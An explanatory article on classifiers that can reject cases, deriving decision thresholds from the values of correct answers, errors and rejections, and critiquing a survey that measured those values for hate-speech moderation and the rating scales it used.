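# Using surveys to set the trade-off between a model's errors and its rejections

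## How the values of correct, wrong and rejected answers set a threshold

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or social media posts into hate speech or harmless. A classifier with a reject option can also decline to decide and leave the case to a person or a default procedure. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace research on such systems back to 1970. The usual reason for building them, they write, is that a wrong prediction can have serious consequences in fields such as medical diagnosis, and a human expert can take the doubtful cases. Language models do the same thing when they decline to answer a question, which is usually called abstention.

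How sure a system should be before it answers depends on what a correct answer, a wrong answer and a rejection are each worth. One way to find these values is to survey people. A short calculation turns the values into a threshold, and it determines what the survey would have to measure.

### Outcomes and confidence

For example, a machine in a sorting office might read handwritten postcodes. If it reads a postcode correctly, the letter goes to the right town without anyone handling it. If it reads it wrongly, the letter goes to the wrong town and arrives days late. If it rejects the letter, a clerk reads the address instead.

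The machine gives each reading a confidence, a probability from 0 to 1 that the reading is right. It rejects any reading whose confidence is below the rejection threshold, τ. For this to work, the machine must be calibrated, meaning that its confidences match how often its readings are right. When a calibrated machine reads letters with confidence 0.8, about 80% of those readings are right.

A machine can be perfectly calibrated and still not help in choosing which letters to give the clerk. This would happen if it gave every letter a confidence of 0.7 and read 70% of them correctly. Casati, Noël and Yang (2021) make this point in *On the Value of ML Models*, arguing against the common practice of scoring models by calibration error.

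### Deriving the threshold

Write V_c for the value of a correct answer, V_w for the value of a wrong one and V_r for the value of a rejection, all on one scale. Suppose the machine has confidence p in its reading. If it answers, it is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average the answer is worth

p·V_c + (1 − p)·V_w

A rejection is worth V_r whatever p is. The machine should therefore answer when

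p·V_c + (1 − p)·V_w ≥ V_r

The left side equals V_w + p·(V_c − V_w). Subtract V_w from both sides, then divide by V_c − V_w, which is positive as long as a correct answer is better than a wrong one:

p ≥ (V_r − V_w) / (V_c − V_w) = τ

The top of the fraction is how much better a rejection is than an error, and the bottom is how much better a correct answer is than an error. When p equals τ, the two actions have the same value. The threshold falls between 0 and 1 only if a rejection is better than an error but worse than a correct answer. If errors were no worse than rejections, the machine should never reject, and if rejections were as good as correct answers, there would be no reason to run the machine.

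V_r has to account for everything that follows the handover, including the clerk's time, the delay and the clerk's own misreadings. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes methods that model the human's errors explicitly. These methods give the human decision a loss that can stay above zero even when the human is right, because asking a person uses resources.

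For example, suppose a correct reading is worth 10, a rejection 2 and an error −30. Then τ = (2 + 30) / (10 + 30) = 0.8. If the machine reads a letter with confidence 0.9, answering has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, which is more than the 2 for a rejection. At confidence 0.7, answering has an expected value of −2, so the letter should go to the clerk.

The values of a correct answer and a rejection now stay fixed, and only the value of an error changes. In the middle column, both the loss from an error and the gain from a correct answer are measured relative to the value of a rejection.

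| Value of an error (V_w) | Cost of an error ÷ gain from a correct answer | Threshold (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −30 | 4 | 0.80 |
| −70 | 9 | 0.90 |
| −150 | 19 | 0.95 |
| −790 | 99 | 0.99 |

The thresholds get closer together near 1. At the bottom of the table, making the value of an error about five times as negative raises τ only from 0.95 to 0.99, but this cuts the highest acceptable chance of error on a single letter from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. The threshold also depends on the value of a rejection. With errors valued at −30, it falls from 0.8 to 0.5 if the clerks are overworked and V_r drops from 2 to −10.

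### Only a ratio matters

Adding the same number to all three values leaves τ unchanged, and so does multiplying all three by the same positive number. The zero can therefore go anywhere, and the convenient place is the rejection. With V_r = 0, write k for the cost of an error divided by the benefit of a correct answer, that is, k = −V_w / V_c. The formula becomes

τ = k / (k + 1)

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*. Casati and colleagues call the same ratio ω, and it also appears as the error penalty λ in language model training. In the postcode example, subtracting 2 from every value gives 8, 0 and −32, so k is 4 and τ is again 0.8.

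A survey only needs to estimate one ratio, but the subtraction is still necessary. People in this example attach some value to a rejection, so dividing the raw 30 by the raw 10 would give an incorrect ratio of 3 and an incorrect threshold of 0.75.

### Chow's rule

The cost-based model of rejection goes back to C. K. Chow, who in a 1957 paper on character recognition put weights on errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and treated the simple case in which every error has the same weight, every rejection has a smaller one and a correct recognition has a weight of zero. Researchers usually cite a later paper, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described an optimum rejection rule and derived a general relation between the probabilities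 of error and rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit the cost-based model to the 1970 paper.

Modern authors usually write Chow's rule in losses. In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the system rejects when the expected loss of its answer is at least c, the loss assigned to a rejection. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss of answering is 1 − p, so the system rejects when p is at or below 1 − c. This is the same threshold as τ, with c = 1 − τ, so the postcode machine has c = 0.2.

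*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-category example with the same cost. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Once the probability is known to be above 0.8, its exact value doesn't matter, so a system can follow the rule without estimating every probability precisely.

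### Two kinds of error need two thresholds

That rejection band is symmetrical because both errors cost the same. In content moderation they may not. A system there can catch hate speech (a true positive), allow a harmless post (a true negative), flag a harmless post (a false positive) or miss hate speech (a false negative). Sayin and colleagues give each outcome its own value and repeat the derivation for each answer the system might give, since a flag can only turn out to be a true or a false positive, and an allowed post only a true or a false negative. With rejection at zero:

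- threshold for flagging = cost of a false positive / (value of a true positive + cost of a false positive)
- threshold for allowing = cost of a false negative / (value of a true negative + cost of a false negative)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both correct outcomes have a value of 1, a false positive has a value of -1 and a false negative has a value of -9. The system should then flag a post when the probability that it is hate speech is at least 0.5, and allow it when that probability is at most 0.1, meaning the system is at least 90% sure the post is harmless. Everything in between goes to a moderator. If the two error values were swapped, the moderator would instead get the posts between 0.5 and 0.9. To distinguish between these two policies, a survey has to ask about false positives and false negatives separately, rather than only how bad "a mistake" is.

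Even five separate values are a simplification. Casati and colleagues list several conditions that may not hold in practice, including that values add up case by case. A few errors each do their own harm, but a great many may also lose a company its customers' trust, which no single error would do. Cases within a category also differ in value, as with a missed insult and a missed threat of violence, which are both false negatives.

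### When the confidence is wrong

The formula treats p as the true probability of being right. Suppose the postcode machine is overconfident, and only 60% of the letters it reads with confidence 0.8 are right. It will still answer at 0.8, and each answer will be worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, while a rejection is worth 2. The office therefore loses an average of 8 on each of these letters, even though its values are right and the threshold follows from them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues more generally that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

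There are two common repairs. An engineer can recalibrate the model and then apply the threshold k / (k + 1), or can try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one that yields the most value. Casati and colleagues show that after the second repair, rescaling the confidences without changing their order adds nothing. Both repairs require k, and neither is safe for inputs unlike anything in the training data. For those inputs, Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate kind of rejection, based on how unfamiliar the input is.

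Miscalibration can greatly reduce a model's value, as Sayin and colleagues showed in a test of two published hate speech detectors on 967 tweets. They scored each detector by its average value per tweet, with a correct answer worth 1 and a rejection worth 0. When an error was worth −8, one detector scored −1.081, so an operator would have done far better to send every tweet to a person. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that changes a model's confidences but not its answers. The score rose to 0, the same as rejecting every tweet, so recalibration removed the loss but did not make the detector useful at that error value.

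### Accuracy already contains a cost

Researchers mostly compare models by accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right. Sayin and colleagues argue that this implicitly puts a number on an error, although part of accuracy's appeal is that it seems not to. Casati and colleagues measure a model's value per case as the number of correct answers minus ω times the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of all cases. When ω is zero, the threshold is also zero, so the model never rejects and the measure equals accuracy. Ranking models by accuracy therefore assumes that a wrong answer is no worse than a rejection. Sayin and colleagues say this is probably one of the worst values one could pick for an error.

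Casati and colleagues note that a model with an accuracy of 0.99 may be worth less than one with an accuracy of 0.01. Suppose the first model is fully confident in every answer, so no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Suppose also that the second model's confidence scores identify exactly the 1% of cases it gets right, so a threshold can reject the rest. The first model is then worth 0.99 − 0.01ω per case, and the second is worth 0.01 at any ω. The second model is worth more when ω is above 98, meaning that the harm from an error is more than 98 times the benefit of a correct answer.

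Less contrived reversals occur in real data. In one experiment, Sayin and colleagues compared four models that predict whether an Amazon review of an electronics product is favourable. The models were trained on reviews of other kinds of product. Three were basic models, namely logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and two neural networks with one and four hidden layers. The fourth, multi-task tri-training, was the best model on a public leaderboard for the task. All four rejected predictions with confidence below k / (k + 1). The scores are average values per review, and the first column, where a wrong answer has a value of zero, is accuracy.

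| Model | k = 0 (accuracy) | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task tri-training | 0.808 | 0.441 | 0.148 | −0.354 |
| Logistic regression | 0.762 | 0.339 | 0.162 | 0.053 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.749 | 0.327 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Network, four hidden layers | 0.735 | 0.240 | −0.143 | −0.780 |

At k = 4, the leaderboard model has dropped from first place to third. At k = 8, it does harm, while two much simpler models remain slightly useful.

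Some of this comes from overconfidence, though, rather than from the change in the penalty for errors. After temperature scaling, the leaderboard model scored 0.112 at k = 8 and logistic regression scored 0.119, a difference too small to support a conclusion. At k = 10 the difference was clear again, with the leaderboard model at 0 and logistic regression at 0.098. So the ranking still depends on the penalty after scaling, but less than the table suggests. The models are old, and newer ones may well have better confidences, but the argument about accuracy would still hold because it is arithmetic.

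### Why the costs are hard to find

All of this assumes that k is known, but it usually is not. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes cost information as usually unknown in practical applications, and *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) expresses doubt that designing a cost function for each problem is feasible. Ruggieri and Pugnana add that the cost of abstaining depends heavily on context. Franc and colleagues point out that the costs of an error and a rejection may be in different physical units.

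Engineers can get around the problem by fixing the highest error rate they will accept among the answered cases and letting the system answer as many as it can, or by fixing the share of cases it must answer and minimising the errors among those. Franc and colleagues prove that these approaches and Chow's cost model all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to reject the cases whose expected loss lies above some cut-off. But any threshold still implies a ratio, k = τ / (1 − τ), between the harm of an error and the benefit of a correct answer. An operator who chooses a threshold of 0.95 for a calibrated system is acting as if an error did 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. With a fixed target, the implied ratio also changes with the cases. If the sorting office insists that the machine read 90% of all letters, the threshold has to come down in a week of bad handwriting,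 as though misdirected letters had become less harmful.

A company can at least ask someone to set the weights. Sayin and colleagues, one of whom works at the software firm ServiceNow, report that they have yet to meet a product manager who gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, and that managers rarely consider a missing answer as bad as a misleading one. This is an informal observation from business software, but it is some evidence against both a ratio of 1 and the ratio of zero implicit in accuracy.

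A product manager is a reasonable judge of these values when the company bears most of the consequences, but in moderation many of them fall on other people. An accountant can work out what a moderator's time on a rejected post costs in wages. There is no market price for the harm to someone who reads abuse that the system let through, or to someone whose harmless post it removed. Setting a threshold requires putting these harms and the wages on one scale. One way to do this is to ask people how good or bad each outcome is, as Lammerts and colleagues did in 2023 with 160 participants and examples of hate speech moderation.

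## What the survey asks people to judge

*How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey about SocialNet, an invented social media platform that uses software to look for hate speech. Participants saw 40 real posts, read what SocialNet had done with each one, and rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with it. The combined ratings became the values of the five outcomes: true and false positives, true and false negatives, and rejections. An earlier master's thesis, *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection* (Lammerts, 2022), also describes the survey and reproduces all the posts and instructions.

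### Whose values they are

Lammerts first tried to express the values in money, starting with those of the company that runs the platform. This was difficult for anything beyond moderators' wages, because companies disclose little about how they moderate and it is unclear what a company loses when it hides a harmless post. Germany approved fines of up to 50 million euros for platforms that leave hate speech up too long, but a cost per post can't be derived from such a fine.

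Pricing the harm to users was no easier, because it would require the probability that a post leads to violence, the number of lives at risk and a value for each life. Lammerts concluded that neither money nor time would work as a measure and measured users' agreement instead.

Lammerts and colleagues therefore took the user's standpoint, which they acknowledge does not fully capture the burden on moderators of reading hate speech. Participants responded as readers, told either that they had just seen the post on their main feed or that SocialNet had kept it off. No scenario had them imagine that SocialNet had hidden their own harmless post, although the person who wrote the post has the most to lose from a false positive.

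### The posts and the decisions

The posts came from a public collection of 13,000 English tweets, which annotators had already labelled as hateful or not, as aimed at a group or an individual, and as aggressive or not. The researchers dropped replies and tweets that mentioned other users, because their context was unclear. To avoid picking many tweets on one topic, they grouped the rest into clusters with similar vocabulary. There were 20 clusters of harmless tweets and 20 clusters of hateful tweets, five for each combination of target and aggressiveness. Three team members then chose one of the five most central tweets in each cluster by majority vote.

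They spread the 40 posts over the five outcomes, with eight scenarios for each.

| Outcome | Posts | What participants read |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 8 hateful | SocialNet is confident that the post is hateful and ranks it lower |
| False positive | 8 harmless | The same |
| True negative | 8 harmless | SocialNet is confident that the post is not hateful and leaves it on people's main feeds |
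| False negative | 8 hateful | The same |
| Rejection | 4 hateful, 4 harmless | SocialNet is not confident enough; a moderator will check the post within 24 hours, and it stays visible |

Every participant rated all 40 posts in random order, and each post had the same outcome for everyone. Each outcome was therefore judged on a different set of eight posts, and its value depends partly on which posts were in that set. The researchers balanced the hateful posts by type, so the caught and the missed posts each include two of every combination of target and aggressiveness. But posts of the same type can still differ greatly. The missed posts include one that expresses a wish to rape a woman and one that wishes someone dead, and Lammerts reports that these two drew the strongest disagreement in the survey. If half the participants had seen SocialNet miss a post and the other half had seen it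 catch the same post, the researchers could have separated the effect of the error from the effect of the post.

The mix of posts matters for false positives too. In *The Limits of Abstract Evaluation Metrics*, Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney (2017) did early work on how people perceive the errors of hate speech detectors, and they argued for measures based on that perception. As Lammerts summarises their results, two detectors with the same precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) can differ in perceived value, depending on who is judging and what kind of non-hateful post the detector flags. Flagging an offensive tweet that isn't hate speech had a low impact, while flagging a neutral tweet had a high one.

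Of the eight false positives in the SocialNet survey, two contain crude sexual words, while another only asks how far you can go down the rabbit hole. If Olteanu and colleagues' finding holds here, a single value for all eight is too high for a detector that mostly flags swearing and too low for one that mostly flags ordinary conversation.

### Down-ranking and the 24-hour check

SocialNet ranks the posts it detects lower instead of deleting them. Participants read that they could still find such a post by scrolling down, and that a harmless post ranked lower could not easily reach its author's followers. Because this penalty is milder than deletion, a false positive does less damage, but a true positive also protects readers less. A platform that deletes posts or suspends accounts could not simply adopt the values that result from this survey.

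The researchers took the 24-hour limit for rejections from NetzDG, a German law that lets the government fine platforms for failing to remove illegal hate speech within that time. Participants learned that a moderator would review the post, but not what the moderator would decide.

Rejecting a hateful post leaves readers exposed to it for up to another day, while rejecting a harmless post changes nothing for them, because it stays up as it would have if SocialNet had allowed it. Lammerts and colleagues nevertheless combine the ratings of all eight posts into one value for rejection. They later say this value is close to neutral because a rejection only delays publication, but participants had read that the post remains visible. If SocialNet hid doubtful posts until a moderator had checked them, the harmless posts would be delayed and readers would be spared the hateful ones.

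### Three questions about each post

Participants first said whether they found the post hateful. They then said whether they agreed with SocialNet's decision, disagreed with it or were neutral. Those who agreed or disagreed rated how strongly, either on an open-ended scale or on a slider from 1 to 100. The researchers counted agreement as positive, disagreement as negative and neutrality as zero.

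Participants had to decide for themselves whether SocialNet was right. For a post left on the feed, for example, they read that the system was correct if the post wasn't hateful, but wrong if it was, in which case people could get hurt. But the researchers sorted the ratings by the labels in the tweet collection. If a participant saw nothing hateful in a post labelled as hate speech and agreed with SocialNet's decision to allow it, the researchers would count that as a positive rating of a false negative.

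Most participants agreed with the label on most posts. Lammerts found three posts where at least 40% did not, and participants were generally neutral about SocialNet's decisions on them. One was a call to build a border wall, labeled hateful in the collection and used in the survey as a false negative. The other two were among the rejections. Sorting each rating by that participant's own answer to the hatefulness question would have measured how people value what they themselves consider an error.

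### The participants

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to be adults who were fluent in English and used social media at least once a month, and they earned £9 an hour. The researchers ran a pilot with 24 people, then the main study with 136. In each, they randomly assigned half the participants to the open-ended scale and half to the slider. To calculate rejection thresholds, they used only the ratings of the 68 people in the main study who had the open-ended scale.

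Participants had to select a particular answer, such as "Orange", in two attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed. Users of the open-ended scale also practised by estimating the lengths of five lines, and the researchers discarded the responses of those who did badly. The consent form gave an estimated time of 22 minutes for the whole survey, or about half a minute per post.

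The figure of 68 per scale comes from a target of 90% confidence and a 10% margin of error. The usual formula for such targets is meant for estimating a percentage, such as the share of people who answer yes, so it does not show how precise a typical rating on an open-ended scale will be. Lammerts reports that almost all participants were between 20 and 30 and that most lived in South Africa or Poland, so they do not represent the world's social media users well. Lammerts lists the small sample and the small number of posts as limitations.

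### The wording change after the pilot

In the pilot, SocialNet removed the hateful posts it detected. Participants agreed with correct decisions more strongly than they disagreed with errors, although Lammerts had expected users to care more about the harm from errors. The ratings also varied a lot from person to person. The researchers suspected that the scenarios were unclear and that removal was too controversial.

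Lammerts and colleagues made two changes before the main study. SocialNet now ranked detected posts lower instead of removing them, and the descriptions explained the consequences in more detail. Participants also read that people expect SocialNet to classify hate speech correctly and that mistakes may cause harm. The researchers say they wanted participants to focus on evaluating harm instead of giving rewards, but participants still gave correct decisions the stronger ratings.

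The pattern remained even though the researchers had changed the wording to push against it, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on the exact wording. The evidence is weak, though, because the two changes may have partly cancelled each other out. Ranking a harmless post lower is less serious than deleting it, while the warning about harm makes the same mistake sound worse. Changing one thing at a time would have been a better test. The pilot was also too small, with only 12 people per scale, to reveal a modest shift.

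The new wording may also have affected how participants rated rejections. In the published sample questions, the warning about harm appears beside SocialNet's confident decisions but not beside a rejection, where participants read only about the moderator and the post staying visible. They had seen the warning in the introduction, but leaving it out beside a rejection could have made the rejection seem milder.

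### From agreement to value

People can strongly agree with a decision that hardly matters to them, so the strength of their agreement does not show how much they value its outcome.

According to Lammerts, participants agreed most strongly, on both scales, with SocialNet's decisions to leave up a tweet reading "It's what I do, it's who I am" and a remark about saying "cheese" without smiling. Very little depended on either decision, so the participants were probably rating how obviously right it was. Their ratings of errors match the stakes more closely, since they disagreed most strongly with the decisions on the two violent posts described above. If agreement ratings overstate the benefit of correct decisions but disagreement ratings don't overstate the harm of errors, the estimated ratio k is too low, and so is the threshold.

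Rejections have a related problem. One rejected post, about a hangover, is plainly harmless. A participant might disagree with SocialNet's decision because they think any competent system should have recognised this. The rating would then measure their disappointment with the software rather than how bad they think it is to need a moderator's check.

Asking about agreement still has some advantages. The question is easy to understand, and it lets people consider fairness as well as harm. Someone may reasonably value a platform that treats posts correctly even when little is at stake. The ratings also follow a plausible order, with errors lowest, then rejections, then correct decisions. But the threshold depends on the distances between the values, not just their order.

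In a question about consequences, participants would learn whether the post is hateful and what happens to it, then compare that outcome with a rejection. For a true positive, the question might read: "SocialNet ranked this hateful post lower at once. A moderator would have done so within a day. How much better is it that this happened at once?" For a false positive, participants would say how much worse it is for a harmless post to be hard to find than to stay visible while a moderator checks it. If they rate the benefit of a true positive at 5 and the harm of a false positive at 20, k is 20/5 = 4, and SocialNet should flag a post when it is at least 80% sure the post is hateful.

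The same approach gives an impractical answer for allowing posts. Readers see a harmless post in the same place whether SocialNet allows or rejects it, so allowing it has no advantage for them. But if the post is hateful, rejecting it limits the damage because a moderator checks it. If only the effects on readers count, SocialNet should therefore never allow a post without a check unless it is certain the post is harmless. That would be unworkable for a large platform. The effects on readers don't include the moderators' work, which someone would have to add before the formula could give a usable threshold. Agreement ratings hide this problem, because participants give high ratings to decisions that allow harmless posts even though a rejection would have left those posts in the same place.

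Researchers can also ask people to judge a whole system instead of single decisions. Kay, Patel and Kientz ask whether users of a given application would tolerate a classifier's level of error. They also ask how people weigh precision against recall, which in moderation is the share of hateful posts that the system catches. These judgements could reflect the loss of trust that comes only with many errors, which ratings of 40 separate posts would miss. To set a threshold, researchers would still have to work out from the answers how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

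## Choosing a rating scale

A threshold depends on the distances between the values of a correct answer, a rejection and an error, so the rating scale needs to record those distances. Lammerts and colleagues considered three formats. A Likert item offers a few labelled options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". The 100-level scale is the slider from the SocialNet survey, with 100 steps of agreement and 100 of disagreement. The survey's open-ended scale uses magnitude estimation, in which people choose their own numbers in proportion to the strength of their judgement.

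Setting a threshold doesn't require ratio data, as long as people rate rejections on the same scale as correct answers and errors. The researchers chose magnitude estimation because they believed ratio data was necessary.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Three runners start a race at 10:00 and finish at 10:30, 10:40 and 11:00. A judge who records only who came first, second and third is using an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not how far apart in time they finished.

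A spectator who arrives late to a race and notes the clock time of each finish is measuring on an interval scale. She can say that the gap between the second and third runners was twice the gap between the first and second, but not that the third runner took twice as long as the first, because she doesn't know when the race started.

An official with a stopwatch measures on a ratio scale. He times the runners from zero at the start of the race, so if they finish in 30, 40 and 60 minutes, he can say the third took twice as long as the first.

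The spectator can take ratios of the gaps between the runners' times, but not of the times themselves. The threshold is also a ratio of gaps between values.

### What a threshold requires

In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts and colleagues call the ratios between people's ratings essential for finding the best threshold. Lammerts left the slider ratings out of the threshold calculation because he thought a slider does not provide ratio data.

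On an interval scale, the unit and the zero are both arbitrary. Anyone can multiply every value by a positive number a and add another number b without losing information, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. As noted earlier, neither change affects the threshold, and a little algebra proves it. Each value V becomes aV + b, and the threshold becomes

τ′ = [(aV_r + b) − (aV_w + b)] / [(aV_c + b) − (aV_w + b)]

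The two b's cancel in the top of the fraction and again in the bottom, which leaves

τ′ = a(V_r − V_w) / a(V_c − V_w) = (V_r − V_w) / (V_c − V_w) = τ

The a's then cancel as well, so an interval scale is enough. The table applies this to the postcode machine, whose values were 10, 2 and −30. The last column gives what the threshold would be if the rating of a rejection were replaced with zero.

| Change to the ratings | Correct | Rejection | Error | τ, using the rating of a rejection | τ, using zero for a rejection |
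|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | −30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Double each | 20 | 4 | −60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Add 20 to each | 30 | 22 | −10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Double each, then add 20 | 40 | 24 | −40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Lower only the rejection | 10 | −20 | −30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The bottom row keeps the three outcomes in the same order but changes the distances between them, and the threshold drops to 0.25. Ordinal data are not enough to set the threshold, because any value between 0 and 1 is compatible with the order "error, rejection, correct answer".

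The belief that ratio data are necessary probably comes from Lammerts and colleagues' formula for flagging a post, V_FP / (V_FP − V_TP), where V_FP and V_TP are the values of a false and a true positive. The formula sets the value of a rejection to zero, so it is correct only if participants rate rejections at zero on the scale. In the SocialNet survey, zero meant "neutral", and participants on average rated rejections below neutral on both scales.

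The researchers search for the best threshold with a second formula, which gives the total value that a model delivers at each threshold. The formula contains only differences between the value of an outcome and the value of a rejection, so adding a constant to every rating does not change the total. Multiplying every rating by a positive number multiplies the total by that number at every threshold, so the best threshold stays the same. The search therefore needs only interval data, and the researchers could have used the slider ratings for it if the steps on the slider were equal.

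Ratio data are necessary if the survey fixes the value of a rejection at zero, for example by asking how much better or worse an outcome is than a moderator's check. A harm rated at 20 and a benefit rated at 5 then give the right k only if the harm is four times as large as the benefit.

Even then, magnitude estimation wouldn't be necessary. A slider is also a ratio scale if its steps are equal and its zero means "no better or worse than a moderator's check". The SocialNet slider and the open-ended scale had the same neutral point, so if one had a true zero, the other did too.

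The proof assumes that a respondent uses the same unit and zero point for all of their ratings. These may differ between respondents, so researchers rescale the answers before combining them.

### Likert items

On a typical five-point Likert item, a respondent picks one option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher codes the options as 1 to 5. The respondent never confirms that the steps between options are equal. Lammerts explains that the options have a known order, but the distance from "neutral" to "agree" may differ from the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree".

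For example, a respondent might strongly agree with a correct decision, strongly disagree with an error and be neutral about a rejection. Coded as 5, 1 and 3, these answers give a threshold of 0.5. But the respondent would give the same answers if they felt that "neutral" was three times as far from "strongly disagree" as from "strongly agree", and the threshold should then be 0.75.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Some say that even averaging Likert answers is improper, while others treat a scale made up of several items as interval data. Lammerts reports both views and rejects Likert scales because interval data would still fall short of ratio data, but interval data would be enough. In the later paper, Lammerts and colleagues give a better reason, which is that Likert items do not measure distances at all.

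Linguists have had the same argument about judgements of acceptability, or how good or bad a sentence sounds to a speaker of the language. In *Judgment Data*, Schütze and Sprouse (2011) say Likert scales have the advantage of being numerical and intuitive. But they also point out that a respondent who wants to answer 3.5 can't, so we can't be sure that people treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

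They suggest showing example sentences at the start to establish some of the points on the scale. Researchers can also rescale each person's answers to correct for people who use only part of the scale, such as 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale. But rescaling stretches or shifts all of a person's answers together, so it can't correct unequal steps between them.

A Likert item also can't record a response stronger than its end option. In Lammerts's example, a respondent chooses "strongly disagree" for the first case and then sees a worse one. They can only choose "strongly disagree" again, so the data don't show the difference between the two cases.

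### The 100-level scale

Lammerts asked slider users to choose a number that matched the intensity of their feeling. The slider put neutral at zero and offered 201 possible answers instead of five or seven.

This solves the problem of the missing 3.5, but the finer steps are not necessarily equal. Someone may move easily from 40 to 50 yet keep 100 for something far worse than a 90. The scale also still has a maximum. A participant who gives 90 to a crude insult that SocialNet missed, and then sees a post expressing a wish to rape someone, has only ten points left to express the difference.

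The survey shows some sign of this. When Lammerts and colleagues plotted each post's typical rating on one scale against its typical rating on the other, the points formed a rough S. They attribute the shape partly to the slider's limits, which make people more likely to choose the lowest or highest value. For harmless posts that SocialNet correctly left up, the typical slider rating averaged 86 out of 100, which left little room for higher ratings.

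A scale's limits can change the threshold considerably. Suppose a respondent who could use any number would rate a correct decision 50, a rejection 0 and an error −200. The threshold would be 200 / 250 = 0.8. The slider stops at −100, so the threshold falls to 100 / 150 = 0.67, and the system would answer in cases where this person would want a moderator to decide.

A ceiling on the ratings of correct decisions raises the threshold instead. Researchers could reduce both distortions by showing participants some of the mildest and most extreme posts before they rate anything, so that they know what the ends of the slider are for.

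### Magnitude estimation

Magnitude estimation comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In *The direct estimation of sensory magnitudes* (1956), the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to rate the loudness of sounds with numbers, giving a sound that seemed twice as loud as another a number twice as large. According to Schütze and Sprouse, Stevens developed the method to avoid the unequal intervals of scales with a fixed set of points. Other researchers used it for brightness, duration and the length of lines.

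Bard, Robertson and Sorace brought the method to linguistics in *Magnitude estimation of linguistic acceptability* (1996). Loudness judgements can be compared with a sound's physical intensity, but no instrument measures a sentence's acceptability. *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) justifies the method on the grounds that people can estimate acceptability in the same way as brightness and loudness.

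In the usual procedure for sentences, the researcher presents a reference sentence, called the standard, and gives it a value such as 100. A sentence that seems twice as acceptable gets 200. Schütze and Sprouse explain that researchers normally choose a standard of middling acceptability. If the standard were a very good sentence, nearly all the ratings would have to fit between 0 and 100.

Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues later used magnitude estimation to measure the relevance of documents in *On crowdsourcing relevance magnitudes for information retrieval evaluation* (2017). Lammerts reports that they compared the results with ratings of the same documents on two established ordinal scales. Others have used the method to measure political opinions and software usability. Lammerts and colleagues took these earlier uses as a sign that it would work for hate speech moderation.

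SocialNet participants had no standard. Lammerts told them to choose any number that seemed appropriate, and to double the previous number if they agreed or disagreed twice as much with the next decision. They could use decimals, and he asked them not to restrict themselves to numbers from 1 to 10. They were also supposed to remember their earlier numbers, which is difficult over 40 posts.

The numbers people give still depend on context when the standard is left out. In *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990) tested a claim that omitting the standard minimises the influence of context. They had people estimate the areas of triangles without a standard and concluded that the estimates were still relative.

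The instructions also give participants no way to compare agreement with disagreement. A participant who has just rated their agreement with one decision at 50 may strongly disagree with the next. It isn't clear what it would mean to disagree twice as much as they agreed, so they may use a separate set of numbers for disagreement.

The proof above then no longer applies, because the two halves of the scale have different units. With ratings of 20 for a correct decision, 0 for a rejection and −20 for an error, the threshold is 0.5. If the participant uses numbers twice as large for disagreement as for equally strong agreement, the error is rated −40 and the threshold rises to 0.67. In both cases, the agreement ratings and the disagreement ratings could each be perfect ratio data on their own.

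### The line-length warm-up

Lammerts borrowed the warm-up task, with its five lines, from Maddalena and colleagues. Participants saw one line at a time and typed a number for its length. If a line looked twice as long as the one before, they were supposed to double their number. They could use any positive whole number or decimal, and they did not have to estimate the length in a unit such as centimetres.

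The task shows whether someone has understood the instructions. It also makes a good screening test, because the researchers know the true lengths and can see whose numbers are far off.

But length may be unusually easy to judge in ratios. *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios of extensive and intensive sensory magnitudes* compares length with heaviness and brightness. A model that assumes people judge ratios fitted the judgements of length well but the other two badly, and most participants could not judge ratios of brightness at all. Agreement seems more like brightness than length, because a person can imagine laying two short lines end to end to make a long one but can't do the same with two mild disagreements. Someone could therefore pass the warm-up and still be unable to do the main task.

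Even when people judge the lengths of lines, the numbers they give depend on more than what they see. In *Generation of multiple ratio scales with a fixed stimulus attribute*, Baird, Kreindler and Jones gave participants different feedback about which numbers belonged to the longest and shortest lines, and the participants produced different ratio scales for the same attribute. Ratios between opinions are unlikely to be more stable than ratios between visible lines.

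### Whether people judge in ratios

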